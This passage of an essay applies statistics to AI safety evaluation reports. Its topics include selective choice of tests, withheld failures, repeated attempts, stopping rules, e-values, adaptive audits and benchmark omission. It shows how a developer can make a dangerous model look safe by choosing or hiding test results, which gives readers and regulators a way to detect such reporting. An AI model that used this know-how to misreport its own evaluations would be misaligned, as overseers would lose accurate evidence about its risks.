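| 1 | 2.6% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 9.5% | 38.7% |

A regulator with a 10% threshold could approve a model that passed A without resolving any dispute about the developer's motives, because the estimate stays below 10% until the ratio exceeds 4.2. It could approve a model that passed B only if the ratio were below 0.70, so the developer would have to persuade the regulator that it picks B mainly for models it has good reason to think harmless.

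Readers can also narrow the range. The choice can't be stronger evidence than the private knowledge behind it. If the most alarming thing an engineer could have noticed would triple the odds of danger, the ratio can't be above 3, however the developer reacts. Reasons for choosing a test that are unrelated to danger bring the ratio closer to 1. Suppose the laboratory used for test A is busy half the time, which forces the developer to use B, and the rest of the time the engineers pick B only when they are worried. The probability of choosing B becomes 0.9 if there is danger and 0.65 if there isn't, a ratio of 1.38, and a pass leaves the probability of danger at 17.9% instead of 29.6%.

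A reader who is unsure about the developer's motive can average over the possibilities. If the developer is equally likely to be evasive or careful, regardless of how dangerous its model is, the probability that it picks B is the average of 0.8 and 0.2 for a dangerous model, and of 0.3 and 0.7 for a harmless one. Both averages are 0.5, so the reader's estimate after a pass on B is 13.6%, the same as if a coin had picked the test. But this estimate is much less stable than the one based on a coin toss. If an employee later revealed that the company avoids strict tests when it is worried, the estimate would rise to 29.6%, and if company records showed the opposite policy, it would fall to 4.3%.

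## Publishing only some of the results

The conditionality principle does not justify running both test A and test B and publishing only B. Under the principle, a reader can disregard a test that a coin flip could have selected but didn't, but here the developer ran test A. In Birnbaum's terms, the experiment actually performed was "A and B", and its outcome was a pair of results. The reader knows one of those results and that the developer published it without the other.

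### True statements and the rules behind them

The Monty Hall problem, a game-show puzzle, illustrates how much that second fact can matter. One of three rooms contains $100,000. The player picks door 1, and the host opens door 2 to reveal an empty room. Should the player switch to door 3? *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) explains that the answer depends on how the host decides which door to open. The table gives the probabilities for three possible hosts, assuming that a host who can open either of two empty rooms picks one at random.

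| Host's rule | Chance of opening door 2 if the money is behind door 1 | Chance of opening door 2 if the money is behind door 3 | Probability that the money is behind door 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always opens an empty door that the player didn't pick | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Always opens door 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Opens a door only if the player has picked the money | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

All three hosts truthfully show that door 2 is empty. By itself, that fact leaves doors 1 and 3 equally likely, which is the right answer only for the host who always opens door 2. Many people get the standard puzzle wrong because they consider the empty room but not the host's decision to reveal it. *Identifying the occurrence or non occurrence* (2018), a paper on bias in such puzzles, adds that it is sometimes impossible to tell whether people who take this shortcut have reasoned badly.

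In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a coin lands heads either two thirds of the time or one third of the time, and the two are equally likely beforehand. Someone flips it ten times and says that flips 4, 6 and 9 came up heads. The probability that the coin favours heads now depends on how the speaker chose which flips to report. If the speaker had decided in advance to report those three flips however they landed, the probability is 89%. If the speaker names three heads at random whenever there are at least three, it is 59%, because a coin with either bias will usually land heads at least three times in ten flips. If the speaker always lists every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is 6%.

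*Filtered Evidence*, a page on the forum LessWrong, defines filtered evidence as evidence that someone has selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. Such evidence can be very misleading, but a reader who knows how it was selected can still use it.

### The reporting probability

To apply this to a safety report, suppose that a test gives result x and the developer publishes it. For each value of θ,

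P(developer gets x and publishes it in this form | θ) = P(x | θ) × P(developer publishes x in this form | x, θ)

The first factor on the right is the face-value likelihood, which a reader would use if nobody had selected the result. The second is the reporting probability. Like the choice probability, it cancels out if it is the same for dangerous and harmless models, in which case the reader can take the report at face value. The two middle columns of the Monty Hall table are reporting probabilities, which are equal only for the host who always opens door 2.

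Suppose a developer runs both tests on every model. If the model passes A, it publishes that result alone. If the model fails A but passes B, it publishes the pass on B, and if the model fails both, it publishes nothing. Suppose also that once we know whether a model is dangerous, its result on A has no bearing on its result on B. The same 1,000 models then produce these reports:

| What the developer publishes | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Probability of danger |
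|---|---|---|---|
| "Passed A" | 20 | 760 | 2.6% |
| "Passed B" | 108 | 38 | 74.0% |
| Nothing | 72 | 2 | 97.3% |

A reader who takes "passed B" at face value puts the probability of danger at 13.6%, but the right figure is 74%. After a pass on B, the developer publishes B alone only if the model failed A, which has a probability of 0.90 for a dangerous model and 0.05 for a harmless one. The ratio of the reporting probabilities is therefore 18:

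0.25 × 0.63 × 18 ≈ 2.84

These are odds of nearly three to one that the model is dangerous. In the earlier example, the engineers' worry led them to pick B, and that choice multiplied the odds by only 2.67 because their worry was a much less accurate sign of danger than test A.

If the developer had published "failed A, passed B", the probability would also have been 74%. A reader who knows the developer's rule can infer the unpublished failure, so the developer gains by hiding it only if some readers don't know the rule.

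### Not knowing whether test A was run

Readers usually don't, and they may not even know whether the developer ran test A. Let q be the probability, before the reader sees the report, that the developer ran A, and suppose it is the same for dangerous and harmless models. A developer that didn't run A publishes a pass on B. After a pass on B, the reporting probability is then (1 − q) + 0.90q for a dangerous model and (1 − q) + 0.05q for a harmless one.

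| Chance that the developer ran A | Probability of danger after a report of only "passed B" |
|---|---|
| 0% | 13.6% |
| 25% | 16.8% |
| 42% | 20% |
| 50% | 22.2% |
| 75% | 33.7% |
| 90% | 49.8% |
| 100% | 74.0% |

At about 42%, the report leaves the reader at the 20% they started with. Above about 42%, a report that contains only a pass makes the model look more dangerous.

A few hidden failures can make a large difference. If the developers of half the models run A, 513 of the 1,000 reports list only a pass on B, and the developers of 73 of those models are hiding a failure on A. Of those 73 models, 54 are dangerous, which raises the probability that a model in the whole group is dangerous from 13.6% to 22.2%. A developer that didn't run A could bring a reader's estimate back to 13.6% by saying so, if the reader believes the developer and thinks it had an innocent reason for skipping the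 test.

### Looking for signs of selection

*When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) proves that readers sometimes cannot detect selective reporting from the published results alone. In one example, the true effects that researchers study follow a bell curve centred on zero, and each measurement has a random error of the same typical size as the effects. For each measurement, the researchers calculate the probability that the true effect is positive, and they use that number as the probability of publishing the result. The published results then look exactly as they would if every true effect were positive and the researchers had published everything, even though a third of them come from negative effects.

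By Bayes's rule, weighting each measurement by the probability that its effect is positive gives the distribution of measurements for positive effects. Honest researchers would publish the same distribution if every effect were positive. A statistical test can sometimes show that results have been distorted, and researchers can calculate a minimum share of studies affected by selective reporting. But *When is p-hacking detectable?* concludes that they can't put an upper limit on how misleading the selection has been. A set of safety results with no sign of tampering is therefore weak evidence that the developer published everything.

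Publishing many results doesn't solve the problem either. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) considers someone who tries a new algorithm on many datasets and chooses which results to show. If the algorithm is no better than the old one, each dataset still has a 5% chance of showing a significant improvement at the usual threshold. With 20 independent datasets, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

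The reporter can mislead readers even when showing half of the datasets. With 20 datasets and no real improvement, the ten best results will typically average about 0.77 standard deviations above zero. An average of only 0.52 is enough to pass the ordinary test, which assumes that nobody selected the ten. A developer could likewise leave a seriously false impression by publishing ten of twenty evaluations.

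### Dawid's selection paradox

Selection doesn't always distort a conclusion. If the developer publishes both results but mentions only the pass on B in its press release, someone who has read the whole report can ignore the press release. The model failed A and passed B, so the probability of danger is 74% whichever result the developer advertises.

Dawid made a general version of this point in 1994. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) quotes his conclusion that for a Bayesian "the face-value approach is fully valid", even when the analyst has picked a quantity after seeing the data. The paper contrasts this with the frequentist view, under which selection changes how often a method errs and the analyst has to adjust for it.

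In *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, the statistician Stephen Senn uses the example of a drug company that measures ten compounds and picks the one that looks most active. A frequentist would lower the estimate for this compound, since the best of ten measurements probably benefited from luck. A Bayesian with a standard prior also lowers it, but by the same proportion as if the company had picked the compound in advance, no matter how many others it beat.

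Senn checked this with a simulation of 1,000 experiments, each on ten compounds. The random error had four times the variance of the compounds' true activity, so in theory the best estimate of a compound's activity was 0.2 times its measured value. Senn picked a compound at random in half of the experiments and the one with the highest measurement in the other half. The fitted multiplier was 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the highest-measured ones. The highest-measured compounds were more active on average, but among compounds with the same measurement, how Senn had picked them made no difference to their average activity.

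A Bayesian whose prior fully specifies the distribution of activity across compounds reasons as if they had already seen thousands of compounds measured almost perfectly, which is why nine more noisy measurements add nothing. Senn therefore considers a more modest prior, under which the ten compounds belong to a chemical family and the Bayesian doesn't know how active that family is. The other nine measurements then help them estimate its activity.

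Senn gives a case in which the best compound measures 3, the others average 1, and random error has half the variance of true activity. If the compounds are unrelated, the estimate for the best one is 2, however many the company tested. If they all have the same true activity, the estimate falls to 1.6 with two compounds, about 1.3 with five and about 1.0 with a hundred. If they are only loosely related, it can rise above 2, because the others' average of 1 is higher than the Bayesian expected. In all these cases the Bayesian uses the actual measurements, and knowing that one compound came first adds nothing. But the answer depends heavily on a judgement about how alike the compounds are. Dawid himself later commented that selection can leave Bayesian conclusions with an "enormously inflated" sensitivity to the prior.

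In a later blog post, *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, Senn adds a case in which even the standard prior doesn't help. A researcher takes 200 measurements of one compound, splits them at random into ten groups of 20, and reports only the group with the highest average. A Bayesian must take account of this selection, because the other nine groups are evidence about the same compound. The same applies to tests A and B, which measure the same capability, and to repeated runs of a single test.

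Dawid's argument applies to a reader who has all the data. Someone who sees only "passed B" doesn't have it, so the selection can still mislead them. *Demystifying the Bias from Selective Inference* (2016) defines selection bias as the difference between an estimate based on the winning measurement alone and one that also takes into account that this measurement won. If the reader conditions on every measurement, the difference is zero, as Dawid said.

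### What the starting probability refers to

Suppose a developer runs only test B and publishes the result only if the model passes. If the model passes, the developer is certain to publish the result whether or not the model is dangerous, so the reader can take the pass at face value and put the probability of danger at 13.6%. The pass is evidence even though the developer would never have published a failure.

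*Bayesian Selective Inference* defines a quantity that expresses this worry, the selective likelihood, which is the probability of the data among only the selected cases. In this example, every published result is a pass, so the selective likelihood of a pass is 1 for both dangerous and harmless models. This suggests that a published pass is worthless as evidence.

Both calculations can be right, because they start from different groups of models. If 20% of all models are dangerous, 13.6% of those with a published pass are. The reader learns something from the publication because a failure would not have been published. But if the reader's 20% refers only to models with a published pass, it already accounts for this selection. The reader already expected another pass of the same kind, so the probability stays at 20%.

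*Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) argues that selection does affect Bayesian inference, so analysts of large datasets should specify, before seeing the data, a rule for when they will draw a conclusion about each unknown. Readers of safety reports should likewise be clear about where their starting probability came from. If it came from the track record of models with good published results, it should not fall again merely because the next model also has one.

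### Withheld results about other dangers

A developer might report a result about one danger and withhold a result about another. The philosopher Matthew Kotzen (2011) argues in *Multiple Studies and Evidential Defeat* that learning about further independent studies should not weaken confidence in the one already read. Effingham and Price (2017) set out this argument in *Multiple studies and weak evidential defeat* and partly disagree with it.

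Their example is a company's study that links peanut butter to lower cholesterol, with a 1% chance of a false alarm. The reader then learns that the company ran 999 other studies, each on peanut butter and a different outcome. About ten of the 1,000 studies would produce a significant result by chance, so the reader might conclude that this was one of them.

Kotzen replies with an example in which 1% of a vat of a million dice always land on six and the rest are fair. If someone draws a die, rolls it three times and gets three sixes, the probability that it is loaded is about 69%. Now suppose that someone rolls 100,000 of the dice three times each and picks one at random from those that landed on six every time. The probability that this die is loaded is also about 69%, because rolling more dice adds fair and loaded dice to the group being picked from in about the same proportion.

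Effingham and Price accept that the mere existence of other studies changes nothing. But they point out that Kotzen's example assumes we know that 1% of the dice are loaded. If we don't, the other rolls help us estimate the proportion. If all 100,000 dice were fair, about 463 would roll three sixes. A total close to that would suggest that loaded dice are very rare and that the chosen die is probably fair. If about 50,000 dice rolled three sixes, roughly half must be loaded, and the probability that the chosen die is loaded would be above 99%. Likewise, we can use the results of the other 999 studies to estimate how often this kind of research finds real effects.

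The argument partly defends a developer that publishes a hacking result and withholds a biology result. If the two capabilities are unrelated, the hacking result is as strong as evidence as it was before, and the reader should be concerned about biology. If both tend to improve together as models become more capable, a hidden failure in biology also raises the probability of dangerous hacking skill. The argument offers no defense in the case of tests A and B, because a failure on A is direct evidence about the capability that B measures.

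### Reading silence

Readers can draw conclusions from a missing result as well as from a published pass. *Learning From What You Don't Observe* (2013) does this for a computer program that diagnoses patients, who typically mention some symptoms and leave out others. For each symptom, the program's designers estimate how likely a patient is to report it if it is present, and how much less likely a patient is to comment on it if it is absent. In one example, a patient who has the symptom is five times as likely to mention it as a patient who doesn't.

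If patients with a rash mention it half the time, and patients without one mention its absence a tenth of the time, silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.50/0.90, or 0.56, so it is moderate evidence against a rash. Silence about subtle symptoms is weaker evidence because patients report them less often. A developer, unlike a patient, usually has more reason to mention that a danger is absent than that it is present, so its silence is a sign of danger.

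Yudkowsky describes a similar problem in which the owner of a box hires a "clever arguer" to persuade a buyer that it contains a diamond. The arguer can say only true things but may leave things out. In a comment on his essay, Yudkowsky explains that the buyer's estimate should rise with each good point and then drop sharply when the arguer stops, because the buyer then knows that there are no more. Another commenter imagines lightning striking the arguer just after the opening sentence. The buyer's estimate should then stay at about 50%, because the arguer didn't choose to stop.

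When readers count silence against developers, those with better results publish first, and the rest then have more reason to follow. Economists call this process unravelling. Suppose every developer has a risk score from 1 (safest) to 5, all five scores are equally common, and a developer can keep its score private but can't lie about it. If nobody published, readers would assume an average score of 3, so developers with a 1 or a 2 would do better to publish. The remaining scores average 4, so developers with a 3 would publish too. Silence would then mean a 4 or a 5, so developers with a 4 would publish to show they don't have a 5. In the end, readers treat silence as a 5, and all the other developers publish without a law requiring it.

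It stops early if some developers are silent for innocent reasons, and the more such developers there are, the more bad results can go undetected. Suppose half of all developers have no score to publish, for reasons unrelated to risk. Readers should then assume an average score of about 3.4 for a silent developer, so developers with a 3 or better still publish, but those with a 4 or a 5 look better if they stay silent. If only 10% of developers lack a score, readers should assume about 4.3, and only developers with a 5 stay silent.

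Unravelling also requires sceptical readers. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in laboratory experiments in which one participant had private information and could disclose it to another. The informed participants disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected the recipients to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many recipients were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

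In the example with five scores, suppose readers keep treating silence as an average score of 3. Developers with a 4 or a 5 can then stay quiet and be judged as a 3, although the true average for silent developers is 4.5. To correct this mistake, readers would have to learn repeatedly what the missing results were, and readers of safety reports are unlikely to get that feedback.

They could also become too suspicious. Yudkowsky warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument on the grounds that someone filtered it. A person who already knows the best evidence on both sides has no reason to infer that more is hidden when one side is repeated, and the facts in the argument still count. Similarly, a critic who has seen both results can't discount the pass on B just because the developer was keen to advertise it.

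### Withholding hazardous details

Unlike most companies, AI developers have an innocent reason to withhold some results, because the details of a biological weapons test can be dangerous. The AAIMES Network recommends different levels of disclosure for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the model's developer. When evaluators can't release a dataset, they should explain how they made and checked it, and possibly provide artificial examples.

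Suppose the developer always runs test A, a biology test, but a security review blocks half of the results regardless of what they are. The developer still hides any failures that aren't blocked. This has the same effect as a 50% chance that the developer never ran A, so a report of only "passed B" leaves the probability of danger at 22.2%. Without the review, it would be 74%. The review makes a dishonest developer's report look much better because most readers can't tell a blocked pass from a hidden failure.

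A withheld result can be evidence about a model even when the review is honest. A model that fails a biology test has probably produced something dangerous, so reviewers have more to block. Suppose they block 60% of failures and 10% of passes, and the developer publishes everything else, including a note that it withheld A for security. Reviewers would then block the result for 55% of dangerous models and 12.5% of harmless ones. The note multiplies the odds of danger by 4.4 and, together with a pass on B, puts the probability of danger at 41%.

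This is a reason to separate a test's details from its outcome. The AAIMES Network says that developers deciding what to withhold are typically concerned with the evaluation's design, such as its questions or the methods that broke a model's safeguards. A developer can often keep those private and still publish the score, as Anthropic did when it reported how many of ten viruses its model had succeeded with in the DNA test. If even the score would help an attacker, the developer has a stronger case for withholding it, but the reader should still allow that the score may have been bad.

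## Stopping early, testing again and choosing among attempts

A developer whose model fails test A can run A again instead of switching to test B or hiding the result. A language model's answers vary between attempts, and in the invented example a dangerous model passes A one time in ten, so a developer who keeps running the test may eventually get a pass. How strongly that pass suggests the model is safe depends on whether readers see all the attempts or only the last one.

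### The stopping rule principle

A stopping rule determines when testers stop collecting results, such as after five attempts, at the first pass, or when the money runs out. According to the stopping rule principle, which Berger and Wolpert discuss, a reader who has the complete results can disregard the stopping rule. The statistician George Barnard proposed the principle in the 1940s because he didn't want an experimenter's intentions to affect the conclusions. When L. J. Savage heard about it from Barnard in 1952, he thought it a scandal that a statistician would suggest an idea "so patently wrong", but ten years later he could scarcely believe that anyone resisted an idea "so patently right".

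The principle follows from the likelihood. Suppose the results x₁, x₂, …, xₙ are independent given θ. After the first result the testers stop with probability s₁, after the second with probability s₂, and so on, and each of these probabilities may depend on all the results so far. The probability of the complete record is then

P(record | θ) = (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₙ₋₁)sₙ × P(x₁ | θ)P(x₂ | θ)…P(xₙ | θ)

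Everything before the multiplication sign describes the testers' decisions. Once the results are known, none of it depends on θ, so it cancels out of any likelihood ratio, as a coin toss between two tests does. This is true even of a self-serving rule like "stop at the first pass". If one team planned exactly three attempts, another planned to stop at the first pass, and both recorded two failures and then a pass, they have the same evidence. The same is true of the two earlier plans that each produced 3 harmful answers in 12 attempts.

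### One pass in up to five attempts

Suppose every developer runs test A until its model passes, but gives up after five attempts. For now, suppose also that the attempts are independent given θ. The usual 1,000 models then give these results:

| First pass | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt 1 | 20 | 760 | 2.6% |
| Attempt 2 | 18 | 38 | 32.1% |
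| Attempt 3 | 16.2 | 1.9 | 89.5% |
| Attempt 4 | 14.6 | 0.1 | 99.4% |
| Attempt 5 | 13.1 | less than 0.01 | over 99.9% |
| Any of the five | 81.9 | 800 | 9.3% |

A reader who sees only "passed A" has to use the last row. A dangerous model has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of passing at least once in five attempts, and a harmless one almost always does. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.41 instead of 0.105, and the probability that the model is dangerous is 9.3%, more than three times what it would be if the test had been run once and passed.

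A reader who has the full record can do much better. Each failure multiplies the odds of danger by 18, so two failures and a pass give

0.25 × 18 × 18 × 0.105 ≈ 8.5

which is a probability of 89.5%. This reader doesn't need to know that the developer would have stopped after five attempts. The reader who sees only "passed A" does need to know, because the limit determines how many failures the developer could have left out. With a limit of ten attempts the figure is 14.0%, and with no limit it is 20%, where the reader started, because every model passes in the end.

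The record has to include every result that influenced the decision to stop or to publish. Lindsey (1997), in *Stopping rules and the likelihood function*, describes an experimenter who makes four trials but leaves out the fourth if it fails. A statistician who sees three trials would naturally treat them as a planned set of three. Similarly, a developer could run test A twice and publish the second result only if it was a pass. A report with a single pass would then mean that the model had passed and then failed, so the probability of danger would be 32.1%, not 2.6%. Lindsey would therefore apply the principle only to stopping rules that depend on results already obtained and reported.

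### When repeats are not independent

The 89.5% figure depends heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent given θ. Repeated attempts often use the same questions and marking software, so whatever caused one failure may cause the next.

Suppose that 160 of the 200 dangerous models fail A every time and the other 40 pass half the time. Of the 800 harmless models, 720 always pass and 80 have a quirk that makes them fail half the time. On a single attempt, dangerous models still pass 10% of the time and harmless ones 95%. But 5 dangerous models and 10 harmless ones would fail twice and then pass, so a model with that record has only a 33% probability of being dangerous. The second failure is much weaker evidence because the quirk that made a harmless model fail once can make it fail again.

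| How attempts are related | "Passed A", with up to five attempts | Two failures, then a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Independent given θ | 9.3% | 89.5% |
| Some models are inconsistent, as above | 4.6% | 33.3% |
| Every repeat gives the same result | 2.6% | Cannot happen |

Correlation between attempts makes repetition less useful to a developer that wants a pass, and it also makes the failures weaker evidence against the model. A developer can help readers judge how strong the correlation is by publishing the results in order and by question, because readers can't see any pattern from a count alone, as with the 12 attempts.

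### When the reason for stopping is evidence

The derivation fails if the probability of stopping depends on θ in a way that the recorded results don't capture. Statisticians call such a stopping rule informative. Berger and Wolpert illustrate the problem with a series of trials whose success rate θ is either 0.49 or 0.51. Results arrive about once a second if θ is 0.49 and about once an hour if it is 0.51. The experimenter stops at the first result that arrives after one minute.

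If the experimenter ends up with 60 results, the successes and failures hardly distinguish 0.49 from 0.51, but the number of results makes it almost certain which is correct. At one result an hour, the first minute would probably have produced none, and the experiment would have ended with a single result. A reader who ignored the stopping rule and looked only at the successes and failures would miss this evidence. If the experimenter also records when each result arrived, the decision to stop depends only on recorded data, and the reader can again ignore the stopping rule.

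The same thing could happen in a test with a fixed time limit. If more capable agents finish each attempt faster, the number of attempts they complete in a day is evidence about their capability. Readers can use that evidence if the developer publishes the times as well as the scores.

An engineer's impressions are harder to record. Suppose a developer normally runs A twice but stops after one pass if its engineers are worried. Whatever the first result was, they worry about 80% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones. The decision to stop then multiplies the odds of danger by 2.67, so the probability of danger after a single pass is 6.6% instead of 2.6%. Berger and Wolpert think that informative stopping rules are rare once the data include everything observed. That is less reassuring for a safety report, because developers observe much that they don't publish.

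They also warn against the common mistake of treating the stopping rule as informative just because the number of attempts carries information about θ. The number often does, as in the table of first passes, but the failures are already in the record, so a reader who took the number of attempts as further evidence would count the failures twice.

### The error-statistical objection

Error statisticians such as Mayo think that trying again changes the evidence even when the reader has the complete record. In a 2025 blog post, *Error statistics doesn't blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* (QRPs are questionable research practices), Mayo says that likelihood ratios measure how well each hypothesis fits the data but not how reliable the method was.

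Her main example comes from Savage. A researcher measures a quantity whose true value is zero and keeps taking readings until the average is two standard errors from zero, where a standard error is the typical size of the average's random error. The result looks significant at about the 5% level, but anyone who keeps going long enough is certain to get it. Instead of 5%, an error statistician would report the probability of getting such a result at or before the point where the researcher stopped. With two looks at the data, each at the 5% level, that probability is about 8%.

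Berger and Wolpert mock this approach with a story about a scientist who brings a statistician 100 readings whose average is two standard errors from zero. The statistician asks what the scientist would have done if the result had not been significant. The scientist would have taken another 100 readings, and under that plan the threshold for significance is 2.18 standard errors, so the result is no longer significant. The scientist takes the extra readings and gets an average 2.2 standard errors from zero, but might have continued if a grant had come through, so the conclusion depends on the grant.

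Mayo calls this "crazy" and says that error statisticians don't require it. If a researcher planned 100 readings and stopped there, the significance level stands, whatever the researcher might have been tempted to do after a disappointing result. A commenter on the post replies that nobody can calculate a significance level without assuming what the researcher would have done with different data. Both points seem right. The calculation needs a plan, and if the researcher wrote one down beforehand, nobody has to guess what they would have done.

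For test A, the two schools agree if the developer publishes only the pass. Both would use the 41% chance that a dangerous model passes within five attempts, instead of the 10% chance for a single attempt. They can differ if the developer publishes the full record of two failures and a pass. An error statistician who asks only whether the model eventually passed would calculate that a dangerous model had a 27% chance of passing by the third attempt, which makes the pass weak evidence of safety. A Bayesian puts the probability of danger at 89.5%. The Bayesian is more suspicious despite ignoring the stopping rule, because the Bayesian calculation includes both failures. An error statistician could reach a similar conclusion by choosing to count failures.

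Savage's example is harder for Bayesians. As the statistician Peter Armitage pointed out, a Bayesian who starts out treating all values as equally plausible is certain to end up with a 95% interval that excludes zero, even though zero is correct. Berger and Wolpert again correct for this through the prior, by giving zero a probability of its own. Suppose a reader gives zero a 50% chance and otherwise expects values spread around zero with a standard deviation of 3, while single readings have a standard deviation of 1. If the average of 10,000 readings is three standard errors from zero, the probability that the true value is zero rises to 77%. But this correction makes the conclusion depend on the prior. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of reforms in statistical practice, likewise reports that stopping rules leave Bayesian measures of evidence unaffected only under specific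 conditions on the prior and the hypotheses.

The danger is much smaller in the two-valued case, which Birnbaum exempted from his criticism. In that case, the chance of misleading evidence of 20 to 1 is at most 5%, no matter when the developer stops testing. With independent attempts at test A, a dangerous model has about a 1.2% chance of ever producing such evidence. A developer that publishes everything therefore can't count on repeated testing to produce strong evidence that a dangerous model is safe.

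### Guarantees that survive early stopping

That 5% limit is the basis of a newer approach, which *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) explains as a betting game. Someone who doubts a hypothesis starts with $1 and bets against it at odds that give no expected profit if it is true. The bettor's capital after each round, called an e-process, measures the evidence against the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the probability that the capital ever reaches $20 is at most 5%, whatever the stopping rule.

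To show that a model is safe, a developer would bet against the hypothesis that it is dangerous. On test A, the bet could multiply the developer's capital by 9.5 after each pass and divide it by 18 after each failure. A dangerous model passes 10% of the time, so if the model is dangerous, $1 becomes on average 0.1 × 9.5 + 0.9/18 = $1. Two passes would turn $1 into about $90, while two failures and a pass would leave about 3 cents.

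The developer has to carry its capital over from one attempt to the next. Chugg and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails if someone makes separate bets and reports only the best result. Over five separate attempts with a dangerous model, the best return averages $3.90. They also explain that if "dangerous" covers many kinds of model, the bettor may claim only the smallest capital that any of them would allow. The bettor therefore cannot win if one of those dangerous models would pass as often as a harmless one.

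Two papers from 2026 use this approach to estimate language models' scores. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, point out that an ordinary 95% confidence interval has its stated reliability only if the number of questions is fixed in advance. If the tester checks the interval after each question and stops when it looks good, it may miss the true score more than 5% of the time. Hsu and Shekhar construct a sequence of intervals, one for each stage of testing, with at least a 95% chance that they all contain the true score. They use earlier models' results to predict which questions will be informative. The guarantee holds even if those predictions are inaccurate, but picking questions uniformly at random sometimes worked better.

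*CELEUS* (2026) describes a similar method that needed 54–62% fewer marked answers than competing methods to reach the same precision. For its guarantee to hold, the developer must fix the model before drawing the pool of questions and must know how likely it was to select each question. A reader would need the developer to disclose both, along with the size of the pool and any earlier runs. The guarantee covers only one run, so it doesn't protect a reader from a developer that tests many private variants of a model and publishes the best.

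Correlated attempts also need care. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests whether image-processing models understand price charts, notes that testers routinely stop early because of budgets or interim results. Shuffling the results is not enough to keep its guarantee, so it groups related results into independent blocks and bets once per block.

### What an adaptive audit can certify

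Safety testers often choose each question after seeing the last answer, which makes it difficult to say what a pass means. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) set up two opposing bets. The first is against the claim that the model performs acceptably on every sufficiently large group of inputs, and winning it shows that the model has a weakness. The second is against the auditor's claim to have a strategy that will find a weakness within a set budget, and winning it means that the model has passed this particular audit.

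Both bets limit false conclusions no matter how the auditor picks questions or when the audit stops. Zhou and colleagues sometimes reached a conclusion after as few as 20 observations. But a pass shows that the model is sound in general only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any weakness that exists, so a weak auditor can honestly pass a dangerous model. A developer that reports a pass should therefore disclose the strategy, the budget, and how large a group of inputs had to be for a weakness in it to count.

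### A Bayesian method for saving attempts

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a method from the UK AI Security Institute that relies on the stopping rule principle. Asking each question five times in a set of 200 tasks with 1,000 questions each takes a million model calls. The software keeps testing only until the Bayesian interval around a score is narrow enough, by default 5 percentage points. It can also stop when more data barely narrows the interval. In nine trial settings, it would have avoided 57% to 97% of the planned attempts, and the scores changed by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

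The principle covers the part of the method that estimates overall scores. Pilditch acknowledges that the principle doesn't strictly cover the part that decides when to stop repeating a single question, because the prior there depends on the results. The width criterion controls how narrow the interval is, but not how often it contains the true value. In simulations, intervals with a nominal 94% probability of containing the true score contained it about 80% of the time.

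This matters most for rare dangerous behaviour. A model that gives dangerous help in 1% of attempts has a 37% chance of giving none in 100, and a run of zeros quickly makes an interval look precise. When the estimated rate is below 1%, the software therefore treats the interval as five times wider than it is. The tester should tell readers whether they kept that setting, what prior and width they chose, how they grouped the questions, and whether the questions were in random order, since the software doesn't shuffle them by default.

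### Comparing models across benchmarks

Stopping rules also affect claims that one model is better or safer than another. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) adapt a method from clinical trials. Testers examine the data in batches and use a stricter threshold at each look, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. Across 1,000 pairs of models that process images and text, their method separated 76% with 95% confidence, while a fixed sample of 1,200 questions separated 55%.

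The tester must fix the number of looks in advance, so a report should state that number, the batch size and the threshold. Arviv and colleagues also do not correct for comparing many pairs, so a developer that publishes one favourable comparison should disclose how many it made.

In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) use scores that developers have published for 148 benchmarks and 354 model configurations. Only about 10% of the possible combinations have scores. A simple average counts a benchmark several times if it appears under several names, so Lin and Lin give less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions. When they added copies of existing benchmarks, models moved an average of 0.63 places in the ranking under this weighting, compared with 1.95 under equal weighting.

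The advantage could reverse when developers reported different benchmarks for their models, until Lin and Lin calculated each model's weights from the scores it had. Their method has no guarantee about error rates or stopping. An omitted score can't affect the ranking, so a reader needs to know which benchmarks each developer ran as well as which it reported.

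## How developers choose what to run and publish

Readers rarely find out how many tests a developer ran. METR (2026), a non-profit research group that evaluates AI models, gave some indication in September 2026. It reported that Anthropic had given it scores on 212 benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) to help it assess Claude Mythos 5.1. The scores covered that model and other Anthropic models. The capabilities chapter of the Mythos 5.1 system card has sections on about three dozen benchmarks.

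Anthropic probably left many scores out of the card, although the number may be well below the difference between those figures. Some of the 212 may be old benchmarks that recent models have saturated, or benchmarks that Anthropic ran only on other models, and the card covers some tests in other chapters. Since Anthropic already had the scores, the gap is evidence about the reporting probability, but it does not show that Anthropic hid alarming results. METR had the longer list, and Anthropic writes that METR's findings were consistent with Anthropic's view that the risk from automated AI research remained low.

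### What developers advertise

Many people first hear about a new model through the developer's announcement. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded every benchmark mentioned in the main announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025, and found 231. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared for only one model. Even the most popular, a mathematics competition called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. For 27 models, the developer mentioned no benchmarks.

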